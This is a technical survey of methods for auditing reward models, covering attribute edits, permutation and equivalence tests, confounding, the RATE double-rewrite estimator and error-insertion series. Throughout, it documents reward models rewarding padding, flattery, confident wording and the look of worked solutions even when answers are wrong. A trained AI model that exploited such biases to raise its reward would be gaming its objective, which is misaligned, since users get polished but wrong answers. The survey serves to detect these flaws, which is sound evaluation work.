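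A reward model can pass the test for reasons other than the proposed behaviour. One prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed behaviour is answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. But the new sentence also corrects the prompt's false premise, and the original answer had said that cattle have wings. Moving the direct statement to a later sentence in the better answer lowered its score by only 1.3 points, from 7.06 to 5.75. This smaller change is probably a better estimate of how much directness adds to the score.

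Another pair shows why open-ended suggestions are useful. The prompt asks for v in 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One answer reaches 24 through several steps, while the other just states 4, and the reward model RM-Mistral-7B prefers the worked answer by 2.4 points. Removing the step-by-step explanation from that answer lowered its score by 3.6 points, and adding one to the short answer raised that answer's score by 1.3. Both answers are wrong, so the reward model was rewarding the appearance of a worked solution. An auditor could turn this into an expected sign by stating that adding steps that lead to a wrong result should not raise the reward. He and colleagues identified six suspect behaviours from 50 pairs scored by the same reward model: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details, mentioning extra uses, sounding decisive, and adding precise-looking ranges of uncertainty.

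Both of these methods need new text, and every rewrite risks changing something it shouldn't. Revel and colleagues avoid that risk by using existing text. They start with a dataset of scored texts, each marked by a language model for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are the targets of training. The other 17, which they call spoilers, include eloquence and positive sentiment. They then regress the scores on the features, with a separate constant for each pair of texts. Each feature's coefficient, called its "feature imprint", estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other marked features stay the same. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 before training on the human labels and 2.09 after. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

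These numbers are correlations. If harmless texts also tend to be shorter, and nobody marked length, part of the 2.09 may be due to length. Revel and colleagues also rewrote a random 1 percent of the pairs in a different tone. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74 to 71 percent, and sentiment was the only feature whose change significantly raised the odds of a new disagreement. Eloquence had a clear imprint in the regression but no significant effect in the rewriting test, so a large imprint is a reason to run an edit test but cannot replace one.

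Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a search that requires a reward model, a set of prompts and a policy trained to write the kind of answer people prefer, but no list of features. At each step, the search picks, from the policy's most likely next words, the one that gives the text so far the lowest reward, with an extra term to keep the language fluent. The result should be a good answer with a bad score. Running the search the other way, with a policy trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers with good scores. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check that the good answers really were good. Their search found wrongly scored good answers more effectively than random edits or the attribute method of Jiang and colleagues did, but it had no such advantage on bad answers.

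The search finds examples of failure but doesn't explain them, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge. Someone still has to read the examples, guess what they have in common and turn the guess into an edit. Whichever method suggests an attribute, the auditor should test it on new prompts, because the original pairs were selected for the reward model's odd behavior on them and will exaggerate the effect.

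### Reward Auditor, step by step

Once the auditor has chosen an edit and the expected sign of its effect, they need a rule for deciding whether the results violate that expectation. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed proposal. The researchers start with pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and measure the reward model's confidence in that answer, which is its win probability against the worse one. They then edit the pair and measure the confidence again. Five of their ten edits change the prompt by adding quotation marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a meaningless username, a meaningless web link, or typing errors. The other five change the answers by swapping in synonyms, making them longer, adding Markdown formatting, translating them, or translating them and adding structure. The expected sign is the same for all ten edits, since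 none should reduce the confidence.

For each pair, the difference D is the confidence before the edit minus the confidence after it. If the confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.84, D is 0.06. Comparing each pair with itself removes the variation that comes from some pairs being easier than others. From N differences with standard deviation s, the method calculates two numbers:

t = mean(D) / (s / √N)

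effect size = mean(D) / s.

The effect size, Cohen's d for paired samples, is the average drop measured in standard deviations. Since t equals the effect size times √N, t grows with the number of pairs even if the reward model's behaviour stays the same.

A permutation test then turns t into a p-value. If an edit has no systematic effect, a drop of 0.06 on some pair was as likely as a rise of 0.06. So the test repeatedly flips the sign of each difference at random and recalculates t. If c of B random versions give a t at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). With 999 random versions, 24 of which give a t at least that large, it is 0.025. Zang and colleagues chose this test because the differences were often far from normally distributed, which makes the standard t-test less reliable. The permutation test does assume that the differences would be symmetrical around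 zero if the edit had no effect.

If ten edits are each tested at the 5 percent level, none has any effect, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a standard way to limit the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/10, the next with 0.05 × 2/10, and so on. It then flags every result up to the largest p-value that is below its threshold. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.2, the first five thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The procedure therefore flags four edits, while a plain cut-off of 0.05 would flag five. Zang and colleagues use a version that treats prompt edits and answer edits as separate groups and relaxes the threshold for an edit when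 real effects seem likely.

They applied the method to 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark with sections for chat, mathematics, code and safety. They write that 21 of the 26 failed on both prompt edits and answer edits in the chat section, but their results table doesn't support this. It shows a significant drop in confidence for at least one edit in 22 reward models, and for both groups of edits in 15. Translation caused a significant drop in all 22, synonyms in 20, and lengthening in only four. The largest effect size for translation was 0.74. Fewer reward models showed any significant drop in mathematics (ten) and code (eight).

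The results for synonyms are the most worrying, because rewording a good answer and a bad one should leave the good one just as far ahead. Expecting no change in the gap after translation is more debatable, because someone who asks a question in English and gets two answers in Chinese may not much care which is better. The lengthening edits also had faults. In the example Zang and colleagues print, the original answer correctly works out that the 23rd of a month is a Tuesday, but the longer version concludes that it is a Wednesday.

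The test can miss failures for two reasons. First, it looks only for drops in confidence. Under the Markdown edit, the confidence of one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, rose with an effect size of 0.49, larger than most of the drops that the table marks as significant. If the check expects no change, this rise is a failure, because formatting changed how sure the reward model was about the content. Zang and colleagues, however, argue that a rise poses no risk. Second, the method compares an edited pair with the original pair, so anything that adds the same amount to both answers' scores cancels out. A reward model could give 2 extra points to every long answer and still pass the lengthening test. Comparing the reward for a single edited answer with the reward for its original would reveal the problem.

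### A margin in the wrong units

A small drop may not matter, so Zang and colleagues include a margin m, the largest drop that the user will tolerate. They define m in units of probability and call a reward model suitable if its average confidence falls by no more than m. But their decision rule compares m with the effect size, which is in standard deviations, so the same number means different things in the definition and the rule.

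Two invented cases show the consequences. In both, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 200 | 2,000 |
| Average drop in confidence | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| t | 2.83 | 2.24 |
| Effect size | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Drop exceeds a margin of 0.03? | Yes | No |
| Effect size exceeds 0.03? | Yes | Yes |
| Drop exceeds a margin of 0.10? | No | No |
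| Effect size exceeds 0.10? | Yes | No |

Both drops are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With a margin of 0.03, the reward model in case 2 is suitable by the definition but unsuitable by the decision rule. With a margin of 0.10, the same is true of the reward model in case 1. When the standard deviation is 0.20, the decision rule is five times stricter than the definition, because an effect size of 0.10 corresponds to a drop of 0.02.

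The standard deviation also differs between reward models and between edits, so a single margin for effect size allows a different average change in each. If the differences in case 1 had a standard deviation of 0.40, the same average drop of 0.04 would have an effect size of 0.10 and would no longer exceed the larger margin, so the more erratic reward model would pass. A reward model whose confidence falls by almost exactly 0.01 on every pair could have a very large effect size, even though nobody would notice the drop in practice.

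None of this affects the main audit tables, where Zang and colleagues apply no margin. Their count of 22 reward models therefore includes any model for which the test detected a drop in probability, however small. They do use a margin in a later experiment that trains policies on ten of the reward models, but they set it to the largest effect size among the drops that were not significant. That margin depends on the results and on how many pairs they tested, not on a judgment about how large a drop is acceptable.

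The repair is simple. The auditor compares the average drop itself with m, and tests whether it is larger than m instead of whether it is larger than zero:

t = (mean(D) − m) / (s / √N).

In case 1 with a margin of 0.03, this gives (0.04 − 0.03)/0.0141 = 0.71, which is far from significant. The drop is real, but 200 pairs are too few to show that it exceeds the margin.

### Comparing reward models with different scales

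Effect sizes are popular because reward models use different scales, which makes raw reward changes hard to compare. An auditor can convert these changes to a common scale in several ways, and should choose one before scoring.

Converting a reward change into a win probability is usually best for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, because the result can be compared with a human reference rate. The conversion makes no sense for a reward model trained on a different objective, such as predicting ratings from 0 to 4, because that training doesn't make a one-point gap correspond to a 73 percent preference.

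Another option is to divide the reward change by the typical spread of scores among ordinary answers to the same prompt. Suppose padding adds 0.5 points under reward model A and 0.2 under reward model B, but the standard deviation of scores within a prompt is 2.0 for A and 0.4 for B. The normalised changes are 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B. Padding matters more under B, where it can reverse the ranking of more pairs of ordinary answers. The normalised change is the relevant one for best-of-n selection, which depends only on how answers to the same prompt rank.

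The spread has to come from answers to the same prompt. A standard deviation taken over a whole dataset also includes differences between prompts, which the usual training loss doesn't constrain. The spread should also come from unedited answers, so that the edit doesn't affect the scale used to measure its effect. Cohen's d breaks this second rule because it divides the average change by the spread of the changes. It describes how consistent an effect is, so an auditor who reports it should also give the average change.

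### Showing that a score did not change

For many edits the auditor hopes to find no change, but an ordinary significance test can't show that. Suppose someone reruns case 1 with 50 pairs instead of 200 and finds the same average drop of 0.04 and the same standard deviation. Now t is 1.41 and the p-value is about 0.08, so the result is not significant, even though the reward model hasn't improved. The 90 percent confidence interval for the average drop runs from −0.01 to 0.09, so the data are compatible with no drop and with a drop of 8 percentage points. An auditor who treated "not significant" as a pass could pass almost any reward model by testing few enough pairs.

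An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses a tolerance band, for example from −0.03 to 0.03, and starts by assuming that the true average change lies outside it. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the average change is a drop of 0.03 or more, and the other of the hypothesis that it is a rise of 0.03 or more. If the auditor can reject both hypotheses at the 5 percent level, they can conclude that the average change is within the band. In practice this is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the band.

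| | Average drop | 90% confidence interval | Result for a band of ±0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.09 | Undecided |
| Case 1, 200 pairs | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 | Undecided |
| Case 2, 2,000 pairs | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.017 | Pass |

Case 2 passes because its drop, though statistically significant, is too small to matter. Case 1 is undecided because its interval crosses the edge of the band, and the remedy is to test more pairs. A reward model fails when the whole interval lies outside the band. Keeping "undecided" as a separate result stops a small sample from counting as a pass or a failure.

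The auditor can calculate in advance how many pairs the test needs. If an edit has no average effect and the standard deviation is 0.20, the test needs about 380 pairs for an 80 percent chance of passing with a band of ±0.03. Halving the band quadruples that number. Scoring text takes little compute, so the harder part is finding enough distinct prompts. Ten edited answers to one prompt provide less information than one edited answer to each of ten prompts, because the reward model is likely to treat answers to the same prompt alike.

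### Changes that cancel out

An equivalence test on the average change can pass an untrustworthy reward model because opposite changes cancel out. Suppose an edit lowers the confidence by 0.20 on half of 400 pairs and raises it by 0.20 on the other half. The average change is zero, with a confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.02, which is well inside the equivalence band even though every pair moved by 20 percentage points. This could happen if a reward model scored lists higher in answers about cooking and lower in answers about grief. That difference might be appropriate, or it might come from an accident of the training data.

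A rule for failure should therefore cover individual pairs as well as the average. The auditor might require the average change to be within ±0.03 and at least 95 percent of pairs to be within ±0.10. An ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score each time, apart from tiny numerical differences, so a large change on one pair comes from the edit. The auditor is uncertain only about how common such pairs are among untested prompts. An LLM judge that samples its verdicts can answer the same comparison differently between runs, so the auditor has to repeat each comparison to separate that noise from the effect of the edit.

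Splitting the results by prompt type often shows why changes cancel out, provided the auditor chose the types beforehand. An auditor who tries enough ways of dividing 400 pairs will eventually find a group in which the edit seems to matter. That finding is a new hypothesis, which needs its own expected sign and a test on new prompts.

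## Editing an answer so that only one thing changes

A rule for failure is only useful if the auditor knows what the edit changed. Suppose a language model adds a compliment to each of 400 answers and the average reward rises by 0.4. If it also corrected some spelling mistakes, part of that increase is not due to the compliments. Researchers measure an attribute's effect by comparing existing answers that differ in it, editing answers by a fixed rule, or having a language model rewrite them. These methods differ mainly in how much else changes along with the attribute.

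### Comparing answers that already differ

The easiest way to estimate an attribute's effect on reward is to subtract the average reward of answers without it from the average reward of answers with it. This can mislead when the attribute is correlated with something else the model rewards. For example, a reward model might give 2 points for a correct answer and ignore length. An auditor scores 100 long answers, of which 80 are correct, and 100 short ones, of which 50 are correct. The long answers average 1.6 points and the short ones 1.0, so the estimated effect of length is 0.6 points, even though the whole difference comes from correctness.

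In ordinary text, attributes nearly always occur together. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give the example of humour in film scripts, which tends to come with optimism and positive emotion. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tests whether LLM reviewers of scientific papers favour certain styles of English, and it faces the same problem because papers that differ in style also differ in content and quality.

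Statistical adjustment can remove the influence of anything the auditor has recorded. In the example, comparing long correct answers with short correct ones gives the right length effect, which is zero. The regression by Revel and colleagues works this way. Lin and colleagues adjust for a numerical summary of the rest of the text. They show that a coarse summary omits features that matter, so the estimate absorbs their effects. A more detailed summary omits less, but it may almost reveal whether a text has the attribute, which leaves few comparable texts without it. Lin and colleagues' method recovered known effects in a test on Amazon reviews. It also bounds the remaining bias, but the bound depends on the user's guess about how much the omitted features matter.

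Collecting more scores does not solve the problem. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove this for a panel of LLM judges. In their simplest model, the panel's scores for an answer are

x = uq + vc,

where q is the answer's quality, c is a surface feature such as length, and u and v record how strongly each judge reacts to them. If q and c are independent and have the same normal distribution, many other choices of u and v produce exactly the same pattern of scores. Even unlimited data can't show which direction stands for quality. An edit that changes c and leaves q alone settles the matter, because the term uq cancels when the auditor subtracts the old scores from the new ones.

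### Editing by fixed rules

In a rule-based edit, a script swaps one figure for another, scrambles letters to make typos, or repeats a sentence. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made small edits of this kind, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". These edits are the easiest to trust because anyone can compare the two texts and list every difference. They work equally well on the outputs of a trained policy.

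A script doesn't take account of meaning, however. Replacing "may" with "will" usually makes a sentence more certain, but it turns "you may not smoke here" into a prediction. Adding the same compliment to every answer measures the effect of that one sentence, including its length, so the auditor needs several compliments and a neutral sentence of similar length for comparison. For some attributes, no simple script can make the change, such as turning a gloomy review cheerful or an unhelpful answer helpful.

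### Rewriting with a language model

Language models can make such changes, but they usually change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to change one attribute and "nothing else". In one original answer, the assistant said it did not understand the term "task rabbit" and asked what the user meant. Told to make the sentiment positive, GPT-4o wrote "Certainly!" and explained that Task Rabbit is a service for finding people to do odd jobs. The reward from ArmoRM rose from 0.077 to 0.108, probably in part because of the explanation, which has little to do with sentiment.

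The attribute may also not apply to a particular answer. One answer in the same dataset was a question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. It had no sentiment to reverse, and after two rewrites it contained the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square".

Reber and colleagues also looked for off-target changes across a whole dataset. They had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of each answer and then reverse it back. If only sentiment had changed, the rewards should have returned to their original distribution, but the distribution shifted.

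### Rewriting twice

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, uses the second rewrite to correct for these changes. Its target is the average treatment effect, a term from medical trials for the average difference that a treatment makes. Here, the "treatment" is the attribute. The average treatment effect is the average of

R(answer with the attribute) − R(answer without it),

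where R is the reward and the two answers are the same in every other respect. Perfect pairs of this kind seldom exist, so an auditor has to estimate the effect. The naive estimator is the comparison of averages described above. The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its rewrite, and RATE compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite.

| | Original has the attribute | Original lacks the attribute |
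|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(original) − R(attribute removed) | R(attribute added) − R(original) |
| RATE | R(removed, then restored) − R(attribute removed) | R(attribute added) − R(added, then removed) |

RATE compares two texts that have both been rewritten. If the rewriter always corrects typos, neither text has any, so typos can't affect the difference in reward. In the Task Rabbit example, GPT-4o kept the explanation when it made the answer negative again, and the reward fell from 0.108 to 0.094. RATE's estimate of the effect of positive sentiment is therefore 0.014 points, compared with 0.031 from the single-rewrite comparison.

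The general argument splits the reward into two parts. Let A(1) and A(0) be the part that depends on whether the answer has the attribute, and let B(e) be the part that depends on e, the features that a rewriter may alter by accident. An original with the attribute has features e₀, its first rewrite has e₁, and its second rewrite has e₂. Then

single rewrite = A(1) − A(0) + B(e₀) − B(e₁)

RATE = A(1) − A(0) + B(e₂) − B(e₁).

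The single-rewrite estimate is off by however much the rewriter's accidental changes raise or lower the reward. In RATE, the leftover B(e₂) − B(e₁) averages zero if both rewrites produce the same mix of accidental features, but it needn't be zero for any one answer. An auditor who uses rewrites should therefore expect the rewriter to cause some large reward changes on individual pairs.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions:

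- Off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriter must be as likely to fix typos when it removes the attribute as when it adds it.
- Off-target changes add to the reward without interacting with the attribute. A typo must cost the same in answers with and without the attribute.

They present these conditions as sufficient, so imperfect rewrites can in principle give a correct estimate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use the same procedure to make the pairs on which they compare preference models with people.

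### A rewriter that also corrects typos

In an invented example, a reward model starts every answer at 3 points, adds 0.5 for a compliment and subtracts 2 if there are typos. The auditor has 100 answers with both a compliment and typos, and 100 with neither. The rewriter adds or removes compliments as instructed, but also corrects any typos.

| | Original | After the first rewrite | After the second rewrite |
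|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a compliment | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Answers without a compliment | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The naive estimate is 1.5 − 3.0 = −1.5, so compliments seem to lower the score a lot. The single-rewrite estimate is 1.5 − 3.0 = −1.5 for the first group and 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 for the second, for an average of −0.5. RATE gives 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 for both groups, which is the true effect.

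If all 200 answers had typos, the single-rewrite estimates would be −1.5 for one group and 2.5 for the other. Each is wrong by 2 points, but in opposite directions, so their average of 0.5 is correct. The errors cancel because the two groups are equally messy to begin with. If one group were messier, the overall average from single rewrites would be wrong.

With the same numbers, RATE's estimate is wrong in two cases where the assumptions fail. Suppose first that the rewriter corrects typos only when it adds a compliment. For the original group with typos, removing the compliment now gives 1.0 and restoring it gives 3.5, a difference of 2.5. RATE's average rises to 1.5, three times the true effect. Now suppose instead that the rewriter corrects typos every time, but the reward model gives nothing for a compliment in an answer with typos. The true average effect over the 200 answers is then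 0.25, but RATE still gives 0.5 because it compares only clean texts.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested the estimators on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change whether it started with a vowel, and rewrote the result to change it back. The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored all the versions.

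One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some" and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review begin with "It" again, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, so starting with a vowel looks 2 points worse than starting with a consonant. RATE compares the two rewrites and finds no difference. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

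For a second test, the researchers treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of review length, which should not affect its scores. They built a series of datasets of about 9,000 reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one short, so a naive comparison of long and short reviews measured sentiment. As the link between length and sentiment grew stronger across the series, the naive estimate rose steeply. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

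These are good tests of whether a double rewrite removes confounding, but weak tests of the direction assumption. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it changes the first letter. It may well add content when it lengthens a review, but most content doesn't affect a sentiment classifier's output. Such additions would affect the score from a reward model that is sensitive to accuracy and detail, and neither test covers that case.

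### What changes for real reward models

In tests on several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found that the naive estimator gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly a product of naive evaluation. This claim should be weighed against other studies' findings on length.

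The method can also change how successful an attempted fix appears. NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. With RATE, the improvement on length looks smaller than with the naive method, and the newer model may have started to penalise complexity. A developer who relied on naive comparisons could overrate the fix and miss this possible side effect.

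A single average can also hide a difference between gaining an attribute and losing it. The average treatment effect on the treated measures how much reward answers that already have the attribute would lose without it. The average treatment effect on the untreated measures how much the other answers would gain with it. Reber and colleagues found that the two can differ substantially. For example, adding a fourth paragraph to a full answer may raise its reward much less than adding a second sentence to a very short one. An auditor who worries that a plain-spoken policy will learn to flatter needs the effect of adding compliments to plain answers, which could be quite different from the effect of removing them from flattering answers.

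When adding an attribute changes the reward more than removing it does, the difference may come from the edits. He and colleagues give an example where the prompt asks why waves are always on land, and the attribute is asking the user which type of wave they mean. Adding this question to a poor answer raised the reward by 2.5 points, while removing it from a good answer lowered the reward by only 0.3. But the edit to the poor answer also replaced an irrelevant closing question about water waves on the moon, so some of the 2.5 points may come from removing that question.

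RATE has a related weakness. For answers that start with the attribute, the version with the attribute has been rewritten twice and the version without it once. For the other answers, it is the reverse. If a second rewrite makes the prose smoother and this raises the score by 0.1, RATE overestimates the effect on the treated by 0.1 and underestimates the effect on the untreated by 0.1. These errors cancel in the overall average when the groups are the same size, but they create a false gap of 0.2 between the two effects. *Style over Substance?* avoids the imbalance by rewriting each paper in both directions and comparing the two rewrites.

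### Lengthening and shortening do different things

The direction assumption is weakest for length. A language model that lengthens an answer usually adds examples, explanations or qualifications, and one that shortens it has to leave something out. If the added material raises the reward by 0.4 points and length itself has no effect, RATE can estimate a length effect of 0.4. Rewriting again won't remove this error, because the extra content is always in the longer text.

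An example from Reber and colleagues shows how much the method can matter. The original answer explains why it feels good to shake one's limbs after stretching, and includes a placeholder for a web link. GPT-4o made it longer and then shorter again, and the ArmoRM reward rose from 0.113 to 0.127 to 0.138. The single-rewrite method compares the longer version with the original and gives length a positive effect of 0.013. RATE compares the longer version with the final one and gives a negative effect of 0.011. The longer version kept the link placeholder and the final one dropped it, so those two texts differ in more than length. One answer proves little about the average, but this kind of change won't cancel out if shortening regularly removes clutter.

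Lost content is a worse problem. Another original answer summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety and scored 0.164. GPT-4o made it less helpful by cutting it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make this helpful again, GPT-4o could not recover the missing details and asked the user for more information, which scored 0.040. RATE therefore estimates that helpfulness slightly lowers the score in this case. The single-rewrite comparison gives a gain of 0.117, which is much more believable.

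Shortening a text can also change how certain it sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that shorter rewrites were more likely to overstate the certainty of the original, as one would expect if words such as "may" and "possibly" are among the first cut. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident wording could then appear to favor brevity. But length explained only part of this. When several models rewrote news, about half of their outputs sounded more certain than the source even at nearly the same length.

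Adding and removing a behaviour differ in edit quality as well as length. He et al. had two language models score edits from 1 to 10 on how well they changed the intended behaviour and preserved everything else. When the rewriter received only a plain instruction, additions averaged 9.4 from both judges, while removals averaged 8.0 from one and 8.4 from the other. Removal is probably harder because the behaviour can be spread through the whole answer.

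### Checking the edits

An auditor can reduce these problems by making smaller edits before scoring anything. He et al. first have a language model find the exact phrases that show the behaviour, then tell the rewriter to change only those phrases. With this method, removals averaged 9.3 and 9.2, almost as high as additions. Part of the improvement may come from case selection, since the method also discards behaviours that are not clearly present in one answer and weak or absent in the other. Shin and Sala add automatic checks and discard any pair that fails them. For example, they tell the rewriter to keep all claims and numbers when shortening a text, and a script can easily confirm that the numbers are still there.

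A placebo rewrite measures how much rewriting alone changes the reward. The same rewriter rephrases the answer without changing the attribute, and the auditor subtracts the resulting reward change from that of the real edit. If adding a compliment raises the reward by 0.7 and the placebo raises it by 0.3, the compliment accounts for 0.4. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar subtraction for verbosity and for emojis and exclamation marks, but in the reward model's internal representations. The subtraction removes only the effects of habits that appear in both rewrites. If the rewriter adds new facts whenever it lengthens an answer, subtracting a placebo of the original length won't remove their effect.

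Placebos also show how unstable individual verdicts are. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested LLM judges that look for the step at which a recorded task went wrong, by paraphrasing short texts in their input. Human reviewers checked 60 of the paraphrased pairs and found no material change of meaning in any of them. The judges' accuracy did not detectably change, but in each comparison roughly 40 of 285 verdicts moved to a different step. If a similar number of verdicts change after a real edit, an auditor should not assume that the edited attribute caused all of the changes.

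Kaliutau gives good reason not to rely on another language model to check that a rewrite preserved the meaning. He planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "often" becoming "always", and four language models judged whether the passage still meant the same. They judged each passage in two versions that contained the same altered sentence. In one version the rest of the passage was untouched, and in the other Gemma, one of the four models, had reworded it. Gemma wrongly approved 34 of 76 passages with the rest untouched and 61 of 77 with the rest reworded, while GLM went from 0 of 74 to 18 of 78. Across the four models, the rate of wrongful approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points.

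A short checklist in the prompt, covering certainty, frequency, scope and similar points, reduced wrongful approvals to 19 of 80 for Gemma and to at most one for each of the other models. The checklist may also lead models to reject good rewrites, but Kaliutau did not test this with full paraphrases. A separate review of 24 reworded passages, done without knowledge of the models' verdicts, found a possible further change of meaning in 20 of them. Any such change was another reason for the models to reject the passage.

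People should therefore read a sample of the pairs. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a practical design in which two raters independently compared 40 original abstracts with rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The raters did not know which model had written which version, and they described recurring differences in their own words. Such free descriptions can reveal changes that a prepared list would miss. For a reward audit, the raters should also not know the scores or the attribute under test. If the edit was supposed to add a compliment but the raters keep mentioning clearer explanations, the auditor has to fix the edit before interpreting the change in reward.

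Repeating the check with rewriters from different developers helps separate the attribute's effect from the effects of one model's habits. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, when text length stayed the same, some models made texts more certain and others made them less certain, depending on the task. If three rewriters produce compliment effects of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, their individual habits probably matter little. Effects of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1 would suggest that the result depends mostly on which model did the rewriting. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the rewriters share a habit, such as correcting typos.

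Whenever a rule can produce the change, the auditor should include a rule-based version. To pad an answer, for example, a person can write sentences that only restate its content, and a script can insert them. Deleting those sentences restores the original exactly. If the reward rises by 0.1 with this padding and by 0.6 when a language model lengthens the same answers, most of the 0.6 increase probably comes from what the language model added or improved.

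## Whether the reward falls when errors are added

Adding a false statement to a factual answer should lower the reward. This expected sign is easier to defend than most because evidence settles whether the statement is false, so the auditor can concentrate on how far the reward falls and why.

### Building the series

Suppose an answer about Apollo 11 says that the mission launched on 16 July 1969, Michael Collins stayed in orbit, the crew collected 21.5 kilograms of rock, and they came down in the Pacific. The auditor writes three faulty versions, with one, two and four of these details wrong. "16 July" might become "13 July", and "Pacific" might become "Atlantic". Swapping one detail for another of the same kind keeps length and style almost constant, whereas adding a false sentence would make the answer longer.

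Each version keeps the previous version's errors, so the difference between neighbouring versions comes only from the new errors. The order of the errors should be randomized for each answer. Otherwise the first step would always measure the effect of a wrong date, and the last step would always include the effect of a wrong ocean.

The details also have to be independent of the rest of the text. If the answer also gives the crew's return as 24 July, after eight days, moving the launch to 13 July makes the answer contradict itself. The reward might fall because of that contradiction, even if the reward model has not learned the Apollo 11 launch date.

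Replacing a detail with a different but true description is a useful control. Writing "a Wednesday in July 1969" instead of "16 July 1969" changes the wording but keeps the sentence true. If this lowers the reward as much as the wrong date does, the unfamiliar wording is probably causing the drop.

Scripts can do much of the checking. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a language model adds one error to a medical answer and lists its changes, and a script confirms that the list accounts for every difference between the original and edited answers. A second language model checks that the error is present, that it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the answer still reads fluently. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) makes and checks its edits without language models. It uses a fixed rule to change the final number of a maths answer or one operator in a program, and keeps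 the first edit that an automatic verifier confirms is valid but incorrect.

### What shape to expect

The reward should normally fall with each added error, but not necessarily by the same amount. One wrong date may make readers distrust the whole answer, so that later errors add little. Or readers may forgive one slip and take a second as a sign of carelessness. The exception is a reward model that estimates the probability that an answer is entirely correct. Its score should drop at the first error and then stay low, because one error is enough to make the answer not entirely correct.

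In the following invented series, the auditor has scored 400 answers and set upper limits on the win probability beforehand.

| Errors | Average score | Reward change | Implied win probability against the original | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | | | |
| 1 | 2.95 | −0.05 | 48.8% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.91 | −0.09 | 47.8% | 10% |
| 4 | 2.85 | −0.15 | 46.3% | 5% |

If the score also falls at every step for 97 percent of the individual answers, the reward model easily passes on direction. But it fails badly on magnitude, because its scores imply that 46 percent of people would choose the version with four errors over the correct one. The reward would have to fall by about 2.9 to meet the 5 percent limit. At the rate in the earlier padding example (0.3 points per 100 words), 50 words of filler would offset all four errors.

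*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) gave language models corrupted evidence and had an LLM judge, DeepSeek R1, rate their reasoning out of 25. Under the heaviest corruption, a Llama model's accuracy in English fell from 80 to 17 percent, but its reasoning score fell only from 19 to 15.5. The score moved in the right direction, but the drop looks small. That may be partly justified, since a fact-checker can reason well from false evidence and still reach the wrong verdict.

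### Severity, and whether the error is visible

A dangerous error should lower the reward more than a trivial one. The cleanest way to test this is to change the same detail by different amounts. If the correct answer gives 4 grams as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, the auditor can replace the 4 with a 5 or an 8. Both edits change one character, but the 8 is much more dangerous, so it should lower the reward more.

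For errors of different kinds, the auditor needs a severity scale, but it can be short. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) defines nine levels, from correct to the most serious errors, but the human ratings in its pilot study reliably distinguished only six. Asking a language model how subtle an error is may not help much. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), GPT-4o rated the subtlety of planted errors on a five-point scale, and its ratings correlated at only −0.115 with the success of seven LLM judges.

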